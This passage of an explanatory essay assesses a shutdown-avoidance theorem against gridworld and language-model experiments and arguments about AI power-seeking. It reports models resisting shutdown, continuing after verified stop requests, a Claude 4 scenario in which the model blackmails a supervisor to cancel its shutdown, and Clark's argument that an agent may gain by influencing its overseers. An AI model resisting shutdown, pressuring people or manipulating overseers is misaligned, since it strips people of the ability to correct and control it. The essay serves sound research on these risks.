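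They also found that GPT-4o's preferences between sums of money at different times followed a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of a reward falls with 1/(1 + k × delay). If k is 1 per month, an agent with such preferences prefers a reward of 15 in six months to 10 in five months, but five months later it prefers 10 at once to 15 in a month. An agent with a fixed discount factor never reverses its choice in this way, so if GPT-4o acted on these preferences, its behaviour would not fit the kind of reward maximization that Krakovna and Kramar assume.

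Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) question whether language models' preferences are stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, they found that the values models express vary considerably with the format of the question. They challenged the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. The original method forced the model to choose, and the result depended on whether it could also express no preference. Averaging over both orders of the options can also hide position bias, because a model that always picks the first option appears exactly indifferent between the outcomes.

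Evidence from actions is easier to interpret, and for small agents some of it suggests fairly consistent preferences. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, for example, a single score per object was enough to predict most of an agent's choices. The objects differed in shape and colour, as those in training had. An off switch may not resemble anything an agent has learned to rank, so we can't infer from a consistent ranking of familiar objects where the agent would rank the switch.

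## What the result says about real agents and about power

Nobody seems to have tested the shutdown theorem directly. A fair test would need agents whose training behaviour we know well enough to say which goals fit it. After training, the agents would have to choose between an action that ends the run and actions that let it continue. They must not have faced that choice during training or been able to reach the new states.

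The test would also need many agents that were trained separately but behaved alike in training. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, each training run is one draw from the compatible goals, so testing a single agent ten thousand times could reveal a lot about its goal but very little about which goals training tends to produce.

With ten places to stay, the theorem and the random draw together imply that at most about one agent in eleven should shut down. If 30 out of 100 agents did so, we could confidently reject the combination. If only five did, the result would fit the model, but also simpler explanations, such as that the agents always move right, avoid anything unfamiliar, or don't detect the switch.

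Experimenters could check for the second of these by replacing the switch with an equally unfamiliar alcove where the agent can stay indefinitely. If agents avoid the alcove as reliably as the switch, they are probably not responding to the end of the run. Experimenters could also vary the number of places to stay. Going from one place to ten raises the theorem's guarantee from 1/2 to 10/11, but should make no difference to an agent that moves right by habit.

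The hardest requirement to meet is that the agents know what the switch does without having used it. A small network trained from scratch has no obvious way to learn this, though an agent that plans with a map of the new level would know it. The text used to train language models describes off switches, but it also includes stories about machines that resist being switched off, so in a sense their training did cover shutdown.

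### Gridworld agents that can prolong a run

The closest reinforcement-learning experiments come from work that the philosopher Elliott Thornley began in 2024. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that builds on Thornley's work. An agent collects coins on a small grid and can lengthen the game by stepping on a button. In Thorstad's example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Standard agents often learn to press it because the extra steps let them collect both coins.

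These agents postpone the end of the run in pursuit of a higher score. Training rewards coins, a longer game offers more of them, and the agents have practised using the button. The experiment has a known reward and a real ending, but it can't show what an agent would do if training had never covered the choice.

Cullen and colleagues wanted to remove this tendency. Their training method, DReST, aims to produce agents that prefer more coins among runs of the same length but have no preference between runs of different lengths. They measure the second property, which they call Neutrality, by

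Neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability that the run has length l. An agent that is equally likely to choose either of two lengths scores 1, and an agent that always chooses the longer one scores 0. Another measure, Usefulness, compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. According to Thorstad, the DReST agents came close to the maximum on both.

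An agent with the intended preferences would fall outside Krakovna and Kramar's model because it could not be maximizing any single total reward. Suppose it has no preference between one coin in a short run and one coin in a long run, or between one coin in a long run and two in a short run. If the options in each pair had equal total reward, then one coin and two coins in a short run would also have equal total reward, which contradicts the agent's preference for two.

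Thorstad objects that this kind of training makes agents less useful. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers two. A standard agent always chooses the long run and collects two coins, while a neutral agent chooses each run half the time and averages 1.5. Both get the maximum Usefulness score. The neutral agent would still choose the short run half the time if the long run offered 100 coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

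### Language models told to stop

Most of the recent evidence about shutdown comes from language models, which Krakovna did not mean the result to cover. Thorstad regards a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, as the most comprehensive. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

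When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction added that the models should comply even if this interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Task completion explains much of this. As Thorstad points out, the models had been given a task and no indication that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Ambiguous instructions probably contributed too. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained that complying meant continuing to request problems. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared when the researchers told the models they were being shut down because a more capable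 system would replace them.

A model that wanted to preserve itself should have resisted more after learning that it faced replacement, so this result counts against instrumental reasoning about survival in those three models. It does not settle the question for later models. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) dates the DeepMind post to July 2025 and Palisade's preprint to September, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in between. Unclear instructions also do not easily explain Grok 4's 67%.

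In another experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Using the secret to pressure a person looks like instrumental reasoning. But the story included a threat, a secret and a deadline, so the model may also have been imitating an AI character from fiction. Testing it in a scenario with the same incentives but a less theatrical plot would help to separate these explanations.

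In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary settings. They cut off recorded sessions of computer work partway through, inserted a request to stop, and recorded the model's response. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check the digital signature to see whether the request was genuine. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests.

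The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software bugs, 3.6% of tests on command-line tasks and 1.4% of tests based on real conversations with developers. In some of these failures, the model carried on even after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Such cases made up 60.8% of the failures in the developer conversations, but only 11.4% in the command-line tasks. Models therefore disregarded a request they had verified in less than 1% of tests in each setting.

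Biyani and colleagues also ran tests in which the model had no way to check the request. In another set, they hid an unauthorised request in a file or query result that the model would read while working, and the right response was to ignore it. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to comply, with check | Failed to comply, without check | Stopped for a hidden request |
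|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ignored none of the requests to stop that it could check, almost a quarter of those it couldn't, and nearly all the hidden ones. That looks much more like caution about who is giving the order than a wish to keep running. Gemini's readiness to stop, by contrast, would let anyone who could plant text in a file interrupt its work.

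The models' stated reasons for carrying on were often that the request seemed suspicious, that the task came first, or that they had nearly finished. After a token budget warning that included an instruction to stop, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A separate model sorted these explanations into categories, and Biyani and colleagues caution that the explanations don't establish what motivated the behaviour. In the tests on software bugs, just over half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason at all.

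In the main tests, models complied most often when they learned that someone had cancelled the task, which is stronger evidence that they were trying to complete it. Cancellation removes the reason to finish the work, but it wouldn't remove a reason to stay on for some other purpose. A model pursuing a high score would behave much the same way, because training that rewards finishing tasks may lead it to treat stopping as failure. Experimenters could distinguish between these two motives by telling models that stopping now earns full marks.

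None of the language-model studies meets the conditions for testing the 2023 theorem. We don't know the models' training behaviour well enough to say which goals fit it, and their training probably included instructions to stop. Each model is also a single outcome of training, so the 9,000 responses Biyani and colleagues collected from each one still count as only one draw from the possible outcomes.

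If we applied the random draw to these models anyway, we would expect most of them to refuse shutdown in most unfamiliar situations. But they usually complied, probably because what they had learned about instructions carried over. They may also have recognised some of the tests and behaved better as a result. The developer conversations make this less likely, since outside judges found them much harder than the benchmark tasks to recognise as tests.

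In all the language-model experiments, the model receives a request, a warning or some other news about the shutdown, whereas in the theorem the agent only has the option to shut down. Thorstad argues that a request can change the agent's decision by giving it evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Suppose an agent expects to gain 10 by carrying on, but after a request it believes there is a 5% chance of losing 1,000 instead. Carrying on is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so it would rather stop. The request has this effect only if the agent counts the harm as a loss, which an agent with the wrong goal may not do.

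### What training contributes

Thorstad's main objection to the theorem is that the random draw leaves out this kind of carry-over. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake. A person who has learned not to steal will walk away, even though they could steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children. In the random draw, walking away is one of several options with arbitrary rewards, and each added option makes walking away less likely.

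He concedes that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and that more would probably make systems safer. Learning not to steal, for example, helps with the snake only if the person sees that taking it would be theft. Similarly, an agent that has never encountered anything like a shutdown request has less experience to guide it. The theorem adds little to this informal argument about gaps in training.

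Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also criticises such theorems for assuming almost nothing about designers. His main target is the work of Turner and colleagues. Part of the criticism doesn't apply to Krakovna and Kramar, because they count only training-compatible goals, but their model assumes just as little about designers in the new situation.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad objects that we can learn little about any actual agent from facts about permuted values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make robbery attractive, but he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour a crime without making him much more likely to commit one.

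He says this claim is hard to assess in the model of Turner and colleagues because that model doesn't include value learning. Krakovna and Kramar's model includes a minimal version of it, a random draw, so the permuted goals in their model are ones that training might have produced. This formally answers the objection, but the strength of the answer depends on the assumption about the draw.

Thorstad calls another difficulty the wise fool problem. Theorists tend to describe agents that are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. In the 2023 model, the agent predicts the results of its actions perfectly in a state it has never seen, but its values there are arbitrary. Defenders can point to CoinRun, where the agent's skill carried over to new levels but the intended goal did not. But the goal that replaced it was far from arbitrary, because it was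 closely related to what training had rewarded.

Thorstad also suggests an easy remedy that would work if the counting arguments were right. We replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Suppose the agent can settle in any of 97 Dreamland states or three states outside it, and the rewards for all of them come from the same distribution. If we ignore delays, the agent enters Dreamland 97% of the time.

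Thorstad says that if defenders accept this prediction, the threat is easy to fix. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see the Dreamland states as much the same, they give up the way of counting that led them to predict shutdown avoidance. This reply is more plausible than accepting the prediction, but it brings back the earlier problem of deciding which states to treat as different.

### From staying on to power over people

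The theorem covers an agent that declines to shut down, walks into an empty room and stays there forever, with no power over anyone. The argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity needs a stronger premise, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things, such as power, so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. A proof that agents avoid shutdown does not establish that premise. Thorstad calls this gap premise shifting and names the 2023 theorem as an example.

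In his view, shutdown avoidance belongs at a later step of the argument. It is a reply to people who say that we could simply switch off a system that was trying to take over, but it gives no reason to think that a system would try. Defenders can accept this and still value the theorem, because the later step matters and Krakovna and Kramar prove nothing beyond it. But they can't treat the result as evidence that a system would try to take over.

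The proof doesn't directly carry over if we replace "shut down" with "leave people in control", because an agent that leaves people in control can go on collecting rewards, and an attempt to take control may fail. Suppose an agent can settle in any of three places if it leaves people in control, and in any of 100 places, including those three, if it takes control. A failed attempt leads to shutdown, which is worth 0. The table gives the share of goals that favour an attempt, ignoring delays.

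| How goals assign rewards to the 100 places | Attempt always succeeds | Attempt fails half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward is uniform between 0 and 1 | 97% | 12% |
| One place has reward 1, the rest have 0 | 97% | 97% |

With uniform rewards, the best of the three safe places is worth 0.75 on average, so few agents would risk it for something slightly better. If only one place is worth anything, an agent that can't reach it safely loses nothing by taking the risk. Neither way of assigning rewards favors any particular place, so we can't tell which row applies by counting permutations.

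Tarsney proves a more general result of this kind. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about. By this measure, survival usually gives more power than destruction, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same results as if it no longer existed. He calls this an idealization. If an agent refuses shutdown and then does nothing, its operators still know that it refused, and they may act differently as a result.

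Other options can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8.3% each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, because it guarantees success, while the second succeeds about 92% of the time. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of about 11%. Tarsney concludes that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

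This limits what we can infer from the shutdown result. An agent that stays on might still have to choose between serving its operators, gathering money and trying to take over. Each choice opens some possibilities and closes others, so we usually can't say which gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

The exception is an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost for certain. With that power, the agent could almost certainly get what it wants most, so hardly any other situation could be better for it. It may still decide that the attempt is too risky. If the best outcome is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, an agent that expects 0.9 without seizing power will try only if its chance of success is above 90%, while one that expects 0.05 will try at anything above 5%.

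Tarsney therefore thinks his results would be more predictive for a system far more capable than everyone around it, and less predictive in a world where many actors hold each other in check, as they do now. This makes the relative strength of AI systems and human institutions important to the argument, but the 2023 model includes neither.

Even near-absolute power need not come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to go along with whatever anyone else suggests, so each has absolute power over the toppings. If people want different things and won't defer, one person's power limits another's, but Tarsney leaves open when agents would have reason to disempower others.

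### A recent argument about human vetoes

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes one connection between shutdown avoidance and power over people. Anyone who can switch off an agent has a veto over its goal. If the agent must keep running to achieve that goal and sees no benefit in correction, a possible veto lowers the goal's expected value. For example, if success is worth 100 and there is a 10% chance that people will stop the agent before it achieves anything, the expected value is 90. Influencing the overseers to reduce that chance to 5% would be worth up to 5 to the agent.

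Clark argues that even a goal of human welfare might not prevent this, because an agent could manage a small group of overseers without making the wider population worse off. Whether it would do so depends on the drawbacks, and complying may have fewer. An agent that expects overseers to catch its mistakes may also want them to keep their veto. Clark acknowledges that showing an agent has an incentive does not predict what it will do.

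Clark cites the 2023 theorem as supporting evidence and at first describes it carefully, as "analytic, not experimental" and dependent on the agent acquiring a goal consistent with its training. The summary that follows overstates the result by saying that power-seeking is "proven or measured" in several settings, including learned goals "under training-compatibility assumptions".

That wording leaves out the random draw and the proof's other assumptions, and the theorem concerns only a single shutdown action. Clark also defines power as a position from which more goals can still be reached, but the agent in the earlier ring example avoids shutdown without having any further choices.

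The overstatement barely weakens Clark's argument, which derives the disadvantage of a veto separately and uses the theorems only as supporting evidence. Clark also says it is an open question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage at all.
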